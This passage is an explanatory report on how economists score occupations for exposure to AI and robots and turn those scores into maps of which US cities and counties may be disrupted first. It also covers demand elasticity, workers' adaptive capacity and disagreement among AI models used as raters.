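# Forecasting Which Places and Occupations AI Will Disrupt First

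## What these forecasts try to predict, and the terms they use

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs try to identify which occupations will lose work to AI first, and use those results to predict which cities and regions will be affected first. Economists, think tanks and international agencies publish them, usually as a score for every occupation and a map based on the scores. Most look two to just over ten years ahead. The places ranked first have changed almost completely since the late 2010s.

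Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019), in *Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, a Brookings Institution study, estimated the share of work in each area that machines could take over. Small industrial areas such as Kokomo, Indiana, and Hickory, North Carolina, had the highest shares, up to 55%. San Jose and Washington, D.C. had the lowest among large areas, about 40%, and the university town of Ithaca, New York, also looked well protected. Six years later, Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* put San Jose and Washington among the most affected places. In March 2026, *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, by Tufts University's Digital Planet research group, projected heavier job losses for Silicon Valley than for any other major metropolitan area and placed Ithaca among the 25 cities at highest risk. The earlier forecasts mostly concerned robots and routine software,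 which explains much of the change. When Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019), in *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?*, scored exposure to AI alone, San Jose already ranked first of the 100 largest areas.

These studies also measured different quantities. The January 2019 percentages are shares of tasks. The later Brookings figures are shares of workers who could see at least half their tasks change (43% in San Jose, 31% in Las Vegas), and Digital Planet's figures are for jobs lost. Treating all three as the same measure overstates their disagreement in some places and hides it in others.

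### Tasks, occupations and exposure

A task is a single piece of work, such as interpreting a test to diagnose a patient. An occupation is the bundle of tasks that goes with a job title. Forecasters usually take both from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists each occupation's tasks, skills and abilities and weights each task by its importance to the job. Another government list, the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), gives each occupation a code, which forecasters can use to match a score for paralegals with the number of paralegals in Toledo. Some detail is lost in the matching. Brookings started with ratings for 858 occupations and ended with 738 codes that matched the local job counts, averaging the ratings where the counts combined occupations.

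Exposure is the degree to which an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. It does not show whether jobs will disappear. The International Labour Organization's brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) stresses that exposure scores leave out relative wages, and therefore whether automating a task would be profitable. The scores are also based on the tasks people do now, whereas earlier technologies often changed how firms organized work as a whole.

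Adoption is the actual use of AI by firms or workers. Displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or hiring because AI does the work. The definition includes hiring because a firm can shrink without dismissing anyone. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reported in 2026 that personnel executives saw AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in dismissals. A local labor market is an area where most people both live and work, such as a metropolitan area.

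Not all authors use these terms this way. Digital Planet calls expected displacement "vulnerability". *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) bases its county scores partly on records of what people do with Anthropic's model Claude, so its "exposure" includes a good deal of adoption.

### The chain from capability to local harm

A forecast that a particular city will suffer has to be right about five things in turn:

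1. AI can do a task that people in the city do for pay.
2. Their employers adopt it.
3. Those employers then need fewer workers, which does not follow automatically, since lower costs can bring in more business.
4. The displaced workers fail to find comparable work, or take a long time over it.
5. Their lost income cuts spending at local businesses, and the damage spreads to people whose own jobs AI never touched.

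The assumed speed of adoption can by itself change a forecast substantially. Digital Planet's central estimate is 9.3 million US jobs lost over two to five years, with a range from 2.7 million to 19.5 million depending on how fast firms adopt AI. Adoption also does not depend only on what AI can do. A 2026 Brookings review, *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, points out that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use.

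Economic theory is weakest on what happens to displaced workers. In their literature review, *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) note that the standard models compare the economy before and after a new technology and assume that people move smoothly into other work, if perhaps at lower pay. Real workers spend time unemployed, and their skills may not fit the openings. Theory better explains how employers decide how many people to keep.

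### How a fall in costs can cut or raise employment

A hypothetical accounting firm has ten accountants, who each work 2,000 hours a year. A tax return takes ten hours, so the firm prepares 2,000 returns a year. It then adopts an AI tool that cuts the time per return to seven hours. Wages are its only cost, so the cost of a return falls by 30%, and competition forces the firm to cut its price by as much.

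The effect on the ten accountants depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The results below assume a constant elasticity.

| Price elasticity | Returns prepared | Accountants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clients buy no more) | 2,000 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 2,390 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 2,857 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 4,082 | 14.3 |

The accountants' exposure is the same in every row. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) gives the general rule. Employment equals the quantity customers demand divided by output per worker, so a 1% rise in output per worker changes employment by roughly (ε − 1)%, where ε is the elasticity of demand. Employment therefore grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

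Bessen, an economist at Boston University, devised the model to explain why mechanizing industries added workers for decades and then cut them. In the 19th century, output per worker in US cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold. Employment still grew, because cloth had been expensive and people wanted much more of it, so consumption rose 100-fold. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995, when buyers already had about all the cloth they could use. Steel and cars followed the same pattern. To forecast accounting jobs, a forecaster would need to know how elastic demand for tax returns and audits is at prices clients have not yet faced.

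Some published forecasts replace this unknown with an average. Digital Planet projects 0.75 percentage points of job loss for each point of automation, deliberately excluding new job creation. That ratio may be accurate as an average over many occupations, but in the accounting firm the same 30% saving could produce either a loss of three jobs or a gain of more than four.

Bessen's rule assumes that technology makes each worker more productive and that the full savings reach the customer, a condition that matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a tool takes over 30% of the hours, but its license costs nearly as much as the wages it saves, so the price falls by only 3%. Staffing then equals 10 × 0.70 × 0.97^(−ε). At an elasticity of 2, the firm needs 7.4 accountants, compared with 14.3 when the full savings reach the customer. Keeping all ten would require an elasticity of almost 12. By this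 arithmetic, "so-so automation", economists' term for machines only slightly better or cheaper than the people they replace, can reduce employment more than excellent tools do.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reaches a related result by simulating a labor market in which AI systems compete with people for positions. At an elasticity of 1.5, where Bessen's rule predicts growth, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, and reduced hiring accounts for more of the lost jobs than layoffs do. At an elasticity of 4, unemployment rises by 0.7 points. AI does about a third of the work in both cases. The exact numbers come from a model and should not go into a forecast, but they suggest that an elasticity just above 1 offers little protection against job losses once AI can fill a whole position.

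How exposure is spread across a job's tasks also matters. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, use two quantities to summarize AI's effect on a firm's demand for an occupation. The first is the average exposure of the occupation's tasks, which lowers demand. The second is the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) explain that concentration can soften the loss or even reverse it, because a worker relieved of one task spends that time on the others. The automatic telephone exchange took over nearly everything an operator did, and demand for operators collapsed. Reading images, by contrast, accounted for only two of the 29 tasks that O*NET listed for radiologists in 2019.

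The saving in the example is fairly high. Cutting ten hours to seven raises output per hour by 43%, while *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites gains of 15 to 30% in most workplace experiments and 20 to 60% in controlled studies. Those experiments, though, used models less capable than newer ones.

### Why places differ

On most maps, a place's score is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by each occupation's share of local jobs, so places differ only through their mix of occupations. The differences are modest because every county has clerks, teachers and cooks. In Brookings' generative AI map, average exposure is 35% in highly urban counties and 30% in rural ones.

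Workers with the same occupation code can face different prospects depending on their industry. One code covers accountants in both hospital billing offices and tax practices. Cheaper bookkeeping will hardly bring a hospital more patients, but lower fees might well bring a tax practice more clients. Firm size also matters. A 2026 analysis in ProMarket, an economics publication, notes that payroll records from large employers can show losses in an occupation while the sector as a whole, including small and new firms, adds jobs. A county that depends on one large back office could therefore fare worse than a county with the same occupations spread over fifty small practices.

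Employment trends also differ by age. Fortune (2026), citing payroll research by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was shrinking by 3.8% a year, while employment of those aged 35 to 40 was growing by 2%. How much AI contributed to that gap is disputed. If it contributed a lot, the effects would appear early in places where many graduates start their careers.

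Remote workers may live far from their employers, so where they live is a less reliable guide to how quickly their employers adopt AI. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) first assumed that all San Francisco Bay Area workers had local employers that adopt AI quickly. Correcting for remote jobs with firms elsewhere lowered the area's projected 2027 score for finance occupations by 16.8%.

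### First affected and worst harmed

The places where AI changes work first aren't necessarily the places where people lose the most. A software developer in San Jose who loses a job probably has savings and many other employers within driving distance. A 58-year-old payroll clerk in a small state capital may have neither.

In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) distinguished exposure to AI from adaptive capacity, a worker's ability to recover from job loss. They scored each occupation's adaptive capacity using workers' liquid savings, their age, how well their skills transfer to growing occupations, and the density of their local labor market. Of the 37.1 million US workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million were in jobs with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million had high exposure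 and low adaptive capacity. Most of them were clerical and administrative workers, and 86% were women.

Highly exposed workers who could adapt cluster in technology centers such as San Jose and Seattle. Those who could not adapt make up 2.4% to 6.9% of employment, depending on the metropolitan area. Their share is highest in smaller college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois. Mark Muro, one of the researchers, explained in Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026) that much of the work at universities and state governments is administrative and clerical.

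The Brookings review of research gives some reason for more hope about the same occupations, observing that clerical jobs are not especially concentrated in particular local labor markets. A displaced clerk may therefore find other openings nearby if AI displaces only a few clerks at a time. If it displaced clerks everywhere at once, they would compete with one another for the remaining jobs. Manning and colleagues concede that their index fits this case poorly because its evidence comes mainly from isolated layoffs.

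### Which evidence observes which link

Exposure scores concern only AI's capability, and *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, classes them as conjecture about that capability rather than measurement. Business surveys and usage records measure adoption. Payroll records, job advertisements and unemployment surveys show changes in employment, but interest rates or an earlier hiring spree can cause the same changes that AI would.

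There is less evidence on what happens to displaced workers. California's tracker of unemployment insurance claims covers people who have just lost work. It shows claims rising among some highly exposed groups, but its creators warn that other economic forces could explain the rise. Research on past layoffs follows workers for longer, but those layoffs were caused by shocks other than AI.

To study the local economy as a whole, researchers compare regions over time. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this comparison using predicted exposure rather than observed adoption. It notes that regional totals cannot trace individual workers and only partly account for migration and commuting. A region's unemployment rate can fall because displaced workers moved away, even if they are still out of work.

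## Scoring occupations by what AI could do

Payroll records and unemployment claims show job losses only after they happen, so forecasters have to start from exposure scores to identify which places will be affected. Every exposure index compares a description of jobs, nearly always from O*NET, with a description of what AI can do. Researchers have drawn the description of AI from expert opinion, patents, lists of AI applications and, since 2023, assessments generated by AI models.

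### Experts, patents and abilities

Frey and Osborne, of the University of Oxford, produced the best-known early index in *The Future of Employment* (2017). They argued that with enough data, computers could take over almost any task that did not run into an "engineering bottleneck". They identified three bottlenecks: perceiving and handling irregular objects, creative work, and work that depends on social intelligence, such as negotiation and care. The first makes cluttered private homes much harder for robots than warehouses with room for large wheeled machines.

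To turn this argument into scores, Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers labeled 70 occupations by hand, 1 if automatable and 0 if not. As American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* explains, they also described occupations by nine variables from O*NET. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to predict the labels from these variables, then used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. Those above 70% counted as high risk and employed 47% of US workers.

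A probability of 0.9 on this index means that an occupation's O*NET profile closely resembles those of occupations the experts labeled 1, not that nine in ten of its workers will lose their jobs. The experts judged whole occupations, although most jobs mix tasks a machine can do with tasks it can't. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, there is no information on whether the classifier sorted the occupations correctly.

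Michael Webb, a Stanford economist, scored occupations using patents instead of expert labels. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, Webb compiled 8,000 verb-object pairs (phrases such as "detect fraud") from 16,400 AI patents. He then looked for the same pairs in job descriptions. An occupation scores high if its tasks often contain pairs that are common in AI patents. Muro, Whiton and Maxim used these scores for the 2019 map that ranked San Jose first.

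Webb's method relies less on opinion, but a patent shows only that somebody thought an invention worth protecting, and the invention may be old. Webb also made a patent index for robots, but Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) object in *How exposed is work to robotics?* that it mostly reflects machines programmed for repetitive factory work in past decades.

Felten, Raj and Seamans compared AI with workers' abilities, leaving tasks aside. They took a list of AI applications from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and asked survey respondents how closely each application related to each of the 52 abilities in O*NET, which range from written comprehension to finger dexterity. Adding up an ability's ratings gives its total relatedness to AI, R. The exposure of an occupation is then a weighted average over the 52 abilities:

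exposure = Σ(R × I × L) ÷ Σ(I × L)

Here I is the ability's importance to the occupation and L is the level of the ability that the job requires. The published scores cover 774 occupations, and *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that Felten and colleagues standardized them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 1 therefore means that an occupation is one standard deviation above the average, but it doesn't show how much of the job AI could do.

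### Whether a language model could halve the time

Most recent studies rely on an index that scores tasks directly. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, defined a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would let a worker of average skill finish it in half the time or less at the same quality. A rater reads each task and gives it one of four labels:

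- **E0:** AI would not halve the time, or the task needs a great deal of personal contact.
- **E1:** A chatbot alone could halve the time.
- **E2:** A chatbot alone could not, but software built on top of one could.
- **E3:** Saving the time would also take a system that can view and create images.

The analysis counts E3 tasks as E2. The main score for an occupation, β, is:

β = share of tasks labeled E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks labeled E2 or E3

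The half weight allows for the extra investment that E2 software requires. Tasks that O*NET lists as core to the occupation count twice as much as supplemental ones. Eloundou and colleagues also report a lower bound, α, which counts only E1 tasks, and an upper bound, ζ, which counts E2 tasks in full.

The example below is a payroll clerk with six tasks. The tasks and labels are invented, but each label follows the rubric's wording or examples.

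| Task | Type | Weight | Label | Contribution to β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write replies to questions about pay | Core | 0.2 | E1 | 0.20 |
| Summarize a short tax notice for managers | Core | 0.2 | E1 | 0.20 |
| Check timesheets against company records | Core | 0.2 | E2 | 0.10 |
| Calculate pay and deductions | Core | 0.2 | E2 | 0.10 |
| Read figures from scanned forms | Supplemental | 0.1 | E3 | 0.05 |
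| Settle disputes in person | Supplemental | 0.1 | E0 | 0.00 |
| **Total** | | **1.0** | | **0.65** |

The clerk's α is 0.40 and ζ is 0.90. The fourth label is doubtful because ordinary payroll software already calculates pay, so a language model might add nothing. Relabeling that task E0 would lower β to 0.55. Eloundou and colleagues report that human raters and GPT-4 had trouble labeling tasks like this one, which existing technology can already do.

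The clerk's score of 0.65 adds up tasks on which AI could save a lot of time, whether the clerk keeps doing them faster or stops doing them altogether. It doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the clerk's work. The core and supplemental weights don't measure hours either, so a task that takes most of a day can count the same as one that takes ten minutes.

Under β, the rubric put 80% of US workers in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. In the human ratings, the share of workers with more than half their tasks exposed was 3% when only E1 tasks counted, and up to 49% when E2 tasks also counted in full. Poets, lyricists and creative writers had the third-highest α, although Frey and Osborne had thought occupations that require a high degree of creative intelligence were unlikely to be automated for decades.

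The labels came from the researchers, from annotators who had reviewed GPT models for OpenAI, and from GPT-4. Eloundou and colleagues concede that the human raters came from few occupations and that good labels would require people who know the work. Humans and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1, but each marked only about 15% of tasks E1, so two raters choosing at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.22 for E1 and 0.59 for β. When E2 tasks counted in full, the human raters found 15 occupations in which every task was exposed, and GPT-4 found 86.

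### How far the 2023 scores have aged

The assumed technology was an early 2023 model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year unless someone supplied it. So reading a long contract or looking up this month's tax rates counted as E2. Current chatbots can do both without extra software.

*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, examines how other researchers have reused the scores. It found that policy studies still use the 2023 scores to assess which workers need protection or which regions are at risk, often without repeating the original warnings. Newer methods circulate mainly among researchers. The 2023 ratings also affect scores based on usage records, because Anthropic's measure gives a task zero if those ratings put it at E0, however often people use Claude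 for it.

Lund and colleagues' more basic criticism is that a list of tasks leaves out judgment, trust and the way one piece of work leads into the next. Eloundou and colleagues had similarly warned that their analysis would largely fail if occupations do not break down into tasks. Newer models cannot fix this, because they would rate the same lists.

### Indices for what AI might learn next, and for robots

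Rating what a model can do today may miss the jobs it will affect in three years. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) therefore rates tasks by how well they suit reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The method works best when a computer can check the result and easily simulate the setting. Psychotherapy meets neither condition very well, whereas software code meets both, since a computer can run a program to see whether it works.

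Their main rater was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which went through 17,951 O*NET tasks. Any task that needs a physical body scored zero, which removed 43.9% of them. The model rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, including how easily someone can verify the output, how quickly feedback arrives and whether software can reach the necessary tools. The task score is:

(average rating − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

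A task with an average rating of 7.75 gets a score of 75. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by O*NET's importance ratings.

Data entry keyers came first at 76, with payroll clerks third at 75. Much of the ranking agrees with that of Eloundou and colleagues, but power plant operators and railroad conductors rank high in this index and low in theirs, because these workers handle little text and monitor systems that software can simulate. Musicians, chief executives and microbiologists show the opposite pattern. Mid-level positions score higher on average (42.9) than entry-level ones (37.0), whereas the usual concern is about the youngest workers, though the index doesn't predict employment, as its creators say.

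Physical work needs its own index, and Sartor and colleagues built one in 2026 by applying the Felten method to robots. From 78 academic, industry and government documents, they derived 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, moving over terrain and planning a path. An AI model rated how closely each capability related to each of the 52 O*NET abilities. It rated each pair 20 times, taking the role of a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer or a safety inspector. The weighted average then works as in the Felten formula.

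Pile-driver operators, sewing machine operators and logging equipment operators rank near the top of the robot exposure index. Professors of foreign languages and political science are at the bottom, along with telemarketers, whom language models threaten far more directly. Robot exposure is higher in low-wage occupations, the reverse of the pattern for language models. Sartor and colleagues call their scores an upper bound because they assume robots will become as general as their developers hope, and they don't account for cost, safety rules or the limits of current hardware. Forecasters can use the index to see which jobs a language-model index leaves out, but not to estimate when robots might reach them.

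Few other countries have anything as detailed as O*NET. According to Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, the International Labour Organization extended the Eloundou approach to the whole world in its 2023 and 2025 scores and tried to separate automation from assistance. Any global index has to account for the different work that the same job title can cover. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that a software developer's tasks in India may differ considerably from those in the United States.

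### The same rubric with different raters

AI models can rate thousands of tasks cheaply, so they have largely replaced human annotators. The choice of model turns out to matter a great deal. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the Eloundou rubric and identical tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Mean exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model as with another, ranging from 0.14 to 0.51, and the models agreed on only 57 to 73% of the labels. (IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, by one of the researchers, presents the same range as a share of occupations, but the paper's abstract refers to mean exposure.)

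Progress in AI can't explain most of this gap, since all three models date from the same period. The gap is a serious problem for forecasting which places AI will disrupt. When Yin and colleagues used the scores to estimate county-level effects, one model's ratings produced a statistically significant negative result, while another's produced a positive result too small to distinguish from zero.

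Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine AI models from three companies rate 44 work activities in each of 25 occupational groups. They then weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each activity was to their own jobs. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

Running the same model twice on the same prompt barely changed the ordering, with a reliability of 0.96 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.89 for GPT-4o (1 would mean an identical ordering). Small changes to the prompt lowered reliability to 0.85. Switching between versions of Google's models lowered it to 0.75, about as much as switching between companies did. A researcher who tests an index on the latest model from each of three companies could therefore miss much of the instability.

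Henseke and colleagues initially counted a task as exposed if AI saved at least a quarter of the time it took. When they raised the cutoff to half, as in the Eloundou rubric, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the ranking of jobs hardly changed. Brookings' figure of 43% for San Jose also depends on its cutoff, which is half of a worker's tasks.

Some of the disagreement comes from how scores weight tasks that need additional software, rather than from AI's abilities. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven models rate 18,796 O*NET tasks, with and without news reports and research abstracts about what AI systems can do. The largest difference from the 2023 scores came from E2 tasks, which need additional software. Their adjusted index, fitted to records of Claude use, counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores when they gave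 E2 tasks the usual half weight, but more when they gave those tasks no weight.

For example, the payroll clerk's score is 0.40 + 0.50δ, where δ is the weight on E2 and E3 tasks, so it passes 0.5 once δ is above 0.2. Below that, the clerk isn't counted among workers with more than half their tasks exposed. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right value, because the weight expresses how much credit to give to software that doesn't exist yet. That goes a little too far for a forecast with a fixed date, because a forecaster can at least estimate how many of the missing tools companies will build by, say, 2029, and later check the estimate against adoption data.

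### Is the ordering steadier than the level?

Much of the criticism of exposure scores matters less when forecasting which places AI will affect first, because that forecast depends on ranking occupations correctly and can tolerate an error in the average score. If one model rates every job twice as high as another does, both give the same ranking.

Henseke and colleagues' results largely support that reply. Their nine models give very different levels of exposure, but the rank correlations between them range from 0.74 to 0.92, with a median of 0.81. The reinforcement-learning index looks more stable. Replacing Gemini with either of two other models gives correlations of about 0.97 between occupation scores. Mouchel and colleagues likewise found that adding outside evidence mostly shifted the level of exposure and had little effect on the ranking.

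A correlation of 0.74 still leaves considerable disagreement. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two models with that correlation will put a randomly chosen pair of items in the same order about 77% of the time, compared with 88% at a correlation of 0.92 and 50% by chance.

The agreement also comes partly from easy comparisons. Any competent rater will place a stonemason below a proofreader, and an index covering the whole economy contains many such pairs. The reinforcement-learning index scores all physical tasks zero, which settles nearly half its task scores without any harder judgment. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that the Felten scores and the GPT-4 version of the Eloundou scores largely measure how cognitive a job is, but that Webb's patent scores do not. If Rai is right, models could agree closely on a ranking that adds little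 to what a forecaster would learn from separating office work from manual work.

The ranking of office jobs is less certain. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed in the Yin study, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. The models also disagreed about advertising managers and chief executives. In the British data, media professionals ranked anywhere from 1st to 15th out of 78 occupations, depending on the model, partly because the survey included only 34 media professionals. Lund and colleagues note that disagreement in the Yin study was greatest for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work. Many maps depend on these occupations, since almost every place has a lot of supervisors.

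Using ranks doesn't always make results consistent across models. Henseke and colleagues converted all their scores to percentile ranks before studying online job advertisements. After they allowed for changes in remote work, seven of the nine models' rankings gave a significant positive link between exposure and advertising after 2022, and two gave a small negative one. Their estimate for pay was negative under all nine. Forecasters therefore have to test how steady a ranking is in the particular calculation where they plan to use it.

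Averaging the ratings of several models helps with some of this. In the British study, one model's ratings had a reliability of 0.75, and the average of all nine had a reliability of 0.96. By the standard formula for averaging raters, three models would reach about 0.90. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) uses the mean of eight models' scores because the models disagreed about levels.

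Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. The models were probably trained on many of the same texts, including years of articles about which jobs AI will take, so their scores may reflect a common belief rather than the task itself. Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data how large such an error might be. Combining indices built by different methods is a better safeguard, since patents, survey answers and task labels are less likely to share the same errors. Lund and colleagues cite work by Frank and colleagues (2025) in which such indices correlated only weakly, and sometimes negatively. Switching methods is likely to change a forecast more than switching models.

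### What to check before adopting an index

The indices rest on different ideas of the technology, and a high score doesn't mean the same thing in each.

| Index | Technology assumed | Source of the ratings | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Computers and robots foreseeable in the early 2010s | Experts and a classifier | The whole job resembles jobs that experts thought automatable |
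| Webb | Inventions in AI patents | Text matching | Tasks resemble patented inventions |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | A list of AI applications | Survey respondents | The job uses abilities related to AI, whether AI helps or replaces workers |
| Eloundou and colleagues | An early 2023 language model and software built on it | Human annotators and GPT-4 | AI saves time, whether it helps or replaces workers |
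| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Models with further reinforcement learning | An AI model | AI could learn to do the tasks on its own |
| Sartor and colleagues | Robots that can handle varied tasks and settings | An AI model | The job uses abilities related to robots, whether they help or replace workers |

A report published in 2026 may use labels from 2023, so its publication date can mislead. How current its scores are depends on when someone last rated the tasks and what technology those ratings assumed. The list of tasks also changes. O*NET has had twelve quarterly updates since 2023, and Lund and colleagues note that these added some tasks, dropped others and changed the ratings of still others.

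To forecast job losses from an index that mixes automation with assistance, a forecaster must first separate the two. Otherwise, a tool that speeds up a lawyer's research would count the same as one that replaces a data entry clerk. The reinforcement-learning index comes closer to measuring automation, because developers design this kind of training to let a system complete a task alone. A forecaster using it would still need to estimate adoption and customer demand.

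Testing whether a ranking is stable takes fairly little work. A forecaster can have two or three other models rate the same tasks, including an older version of one of them, and rerun the whole forecast with each set of scores. Varying the weight on E2 tasks from 0 to 1 also helps. If a city stays among the ten most exposed in every run, its position doesn't depend on a particular rater or weight. If it moves from 8th to 60th, the forecaster should publish that range with the ranking.

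Finally, someone outside the project should be able to see why a task received its score. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel and colleagues propose that developers of exposure measures base their scores on outside evidence, open them to inspection and revalidate them regularly. For the payroll clerk, an inspector would find the label for calculating pay, read the reason for it and ask someone who runs a payroll whether the label is right.

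## Turning occupation scores into a map of places

Most maps turn occupation scores into a score for each place with a weighted average. The standard formula is:

exposure of a place = Σ (occupation's share of local jobs × occupation's score)

A place's score is the sum of the scores of all its occupations, each weighted by its share of local jobs. *Small cities face greater impact from automation* (2017) applied this formula to US cities using Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities. Newer maps differ mainly in their scores and job counts.

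Suppose two towns have only four kinds of job, each with one invented score for language models and another for robots.

| Jobs | Language-model score | Robot score | Share of jobs in Town A | Share of jobs in Town B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.80 | 0.05 | 20% | 2% |
| Clerical | 0.70 | 0.10 | 30% | 15% |
| Machine operation | 0.10 | 0.70 | 10% | 40% |
| Care | 0.20 | 0.10 | 40% | 43% |

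Town A's exposure to language models is (0.20 × 0.8) + (0.30 × 0.7) + (0.10 × 0.1) + (0.40 × 0.2) = 0.46. The same calculation gives 0.25 for Town B. The ranking reverses with the robot scores, which give 0.15 for Town A and 0.34 for Town B. Adding both scores gives 0.61 for Town A and 0.59 for Town B. The towns may face similar amounts of change over a long enough period, but the forecast of which town changes first depends on which technology arrives first.

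The 2017 paper also shows how to find the occupations behind a gap between two cities. Each occupation's contribution is the difference in its job share between the cities, multiplied by the gap between its score and the comparison city's average. By this method, software accounts for 0.10 of Town A's 0.21 lead in the language-model score, clerical work for 0.07 and Town B's many machine jobs for 0.04. Software is only a fifth of Town A's jobs but accounts for nearly half of its lead, so the software score is the one to check first.

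### Maps of exposure in the United States

Brookings' 2025 map combines the 2023 occupation scores from Eloundou and colleagues with local job counts. In California, Santa Clara County in Silicon Valley scores 42.8%, while Mono County in the mountains scores 26.7%. This 16-point gap is about three times the gap between the average highly urban county and the average rural one. Counties differ much less within North Dakota and Mississippi, which have no large technology centers.

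Brookings is not entirely clear about what these percentages measure. It describes them as the share of workers who could see at least half their tasks change, but its method note describes multiplying each occupation's average rating by local employment and adding up the results, which normally gives an average score. The two descriptions agree only if Brookings first converted each rating to a yes or no at the 50% cutoff.

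Indeed Hiring Lab, the research group of the job-search company Indeed, weights its scores by job postings instead of existing jobs. It rated almost 2,900 workplace skills by how far generative AI could change how people perform them, then calculated the share of highly changeable skills in each sector. A metropolitan area's score is the average of those sector figures, weighted by each sector's share of local Indeed postings in the year to May 2026. San Jose scores highest of 386 areas, at 59, followed by Seattle (57) and Washington, D.C. (54). Lexington Park, Maryland, which has a naval air station that tests new military technology, is in the top ten. Homosassa Springs, Florida, and Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, score lowest, at about 40.

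Job postings are more current than employment surveys, but they overrepresent occupations with high turnover. They can also distort a forecast. If AI leads employers in San Jose to stop advertising for programmers, software's share of local postings falls, which lowers the city's exposure score just as the predicted harm begins.

To map robot exposure, Sartor and colleagues averaged their occupation scores within each industry, then weighted the industry scores by each industry's employment in a county. The resulting map is nearly the reverse of a map of exposure to language models. Across 22 broad job families, the rank correlation between robot exposure and AI exposure is -0.93. In New York City, 62% of workers are in industries with low robot exposure and 58% are in industries with high AI exposure. Among states, Wyoming (31%) and North Dakota (28%) have the largest shares of workers in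 industries highly exposed to robots, compared with 12% in New York.

Converting occupation scores into industry scores lets researchers use detailed county data, but it assumes that an industry employs the same mix of occupations everywhere. A county with a bank's headquarters would get the same score for banking as a county with a few branches.

### From exposure to projected job loss

Digital Planet maps both exposure and job loss. Its exposure map applies the standard formula to a blend of three indices: one by Eloundou and colleagues, one by Felten and colleagues, and an older index of how suitable tasks are for machine learning. In Abilene, Texas, for example, 50 chief executives with a score of 0.63 add 31.5 to the total. The total for all occupations is 31,890.5, and dividing it by 63,940 workers gives Abilene a score of 0.50.

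The job-loss map looks like the next step, but Digital Planet's method note shows that it doesn't use the exposure scores at all. It starts from records of what people do with Claude and with Microsoft's Copilot, and proceeds as follows:

1. For each work activity, compare how often people use AI for it with how often workers perform it.
2. Assume that AI already automates 25% of the most affected tasks, and scale the other tasks in proportion.
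3. Move every task forward by the same distance along an S-shaped adoption curve. In the central forecast, a task that is 1% automated today reaches 60%, one at 10% reaches 94% and one at 25% reaches 98%.
4. For each occupation, calculate how much of the work disappears and whether the remaining tasks require more or less expertise.
5. Convert those two changes into a change in employment, using a relationship that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson estimated from recent decades.
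6. Reduce the projected loss for physical jobs by a third, two thirds or all of it, depending on how physical they are.
7. Multiply each occupation's percentage loss by its number of local jobs and add up the results.

The first six steps produce one national percentage for each occupation, so differences between places come only from step 7, which is the standard formula again.

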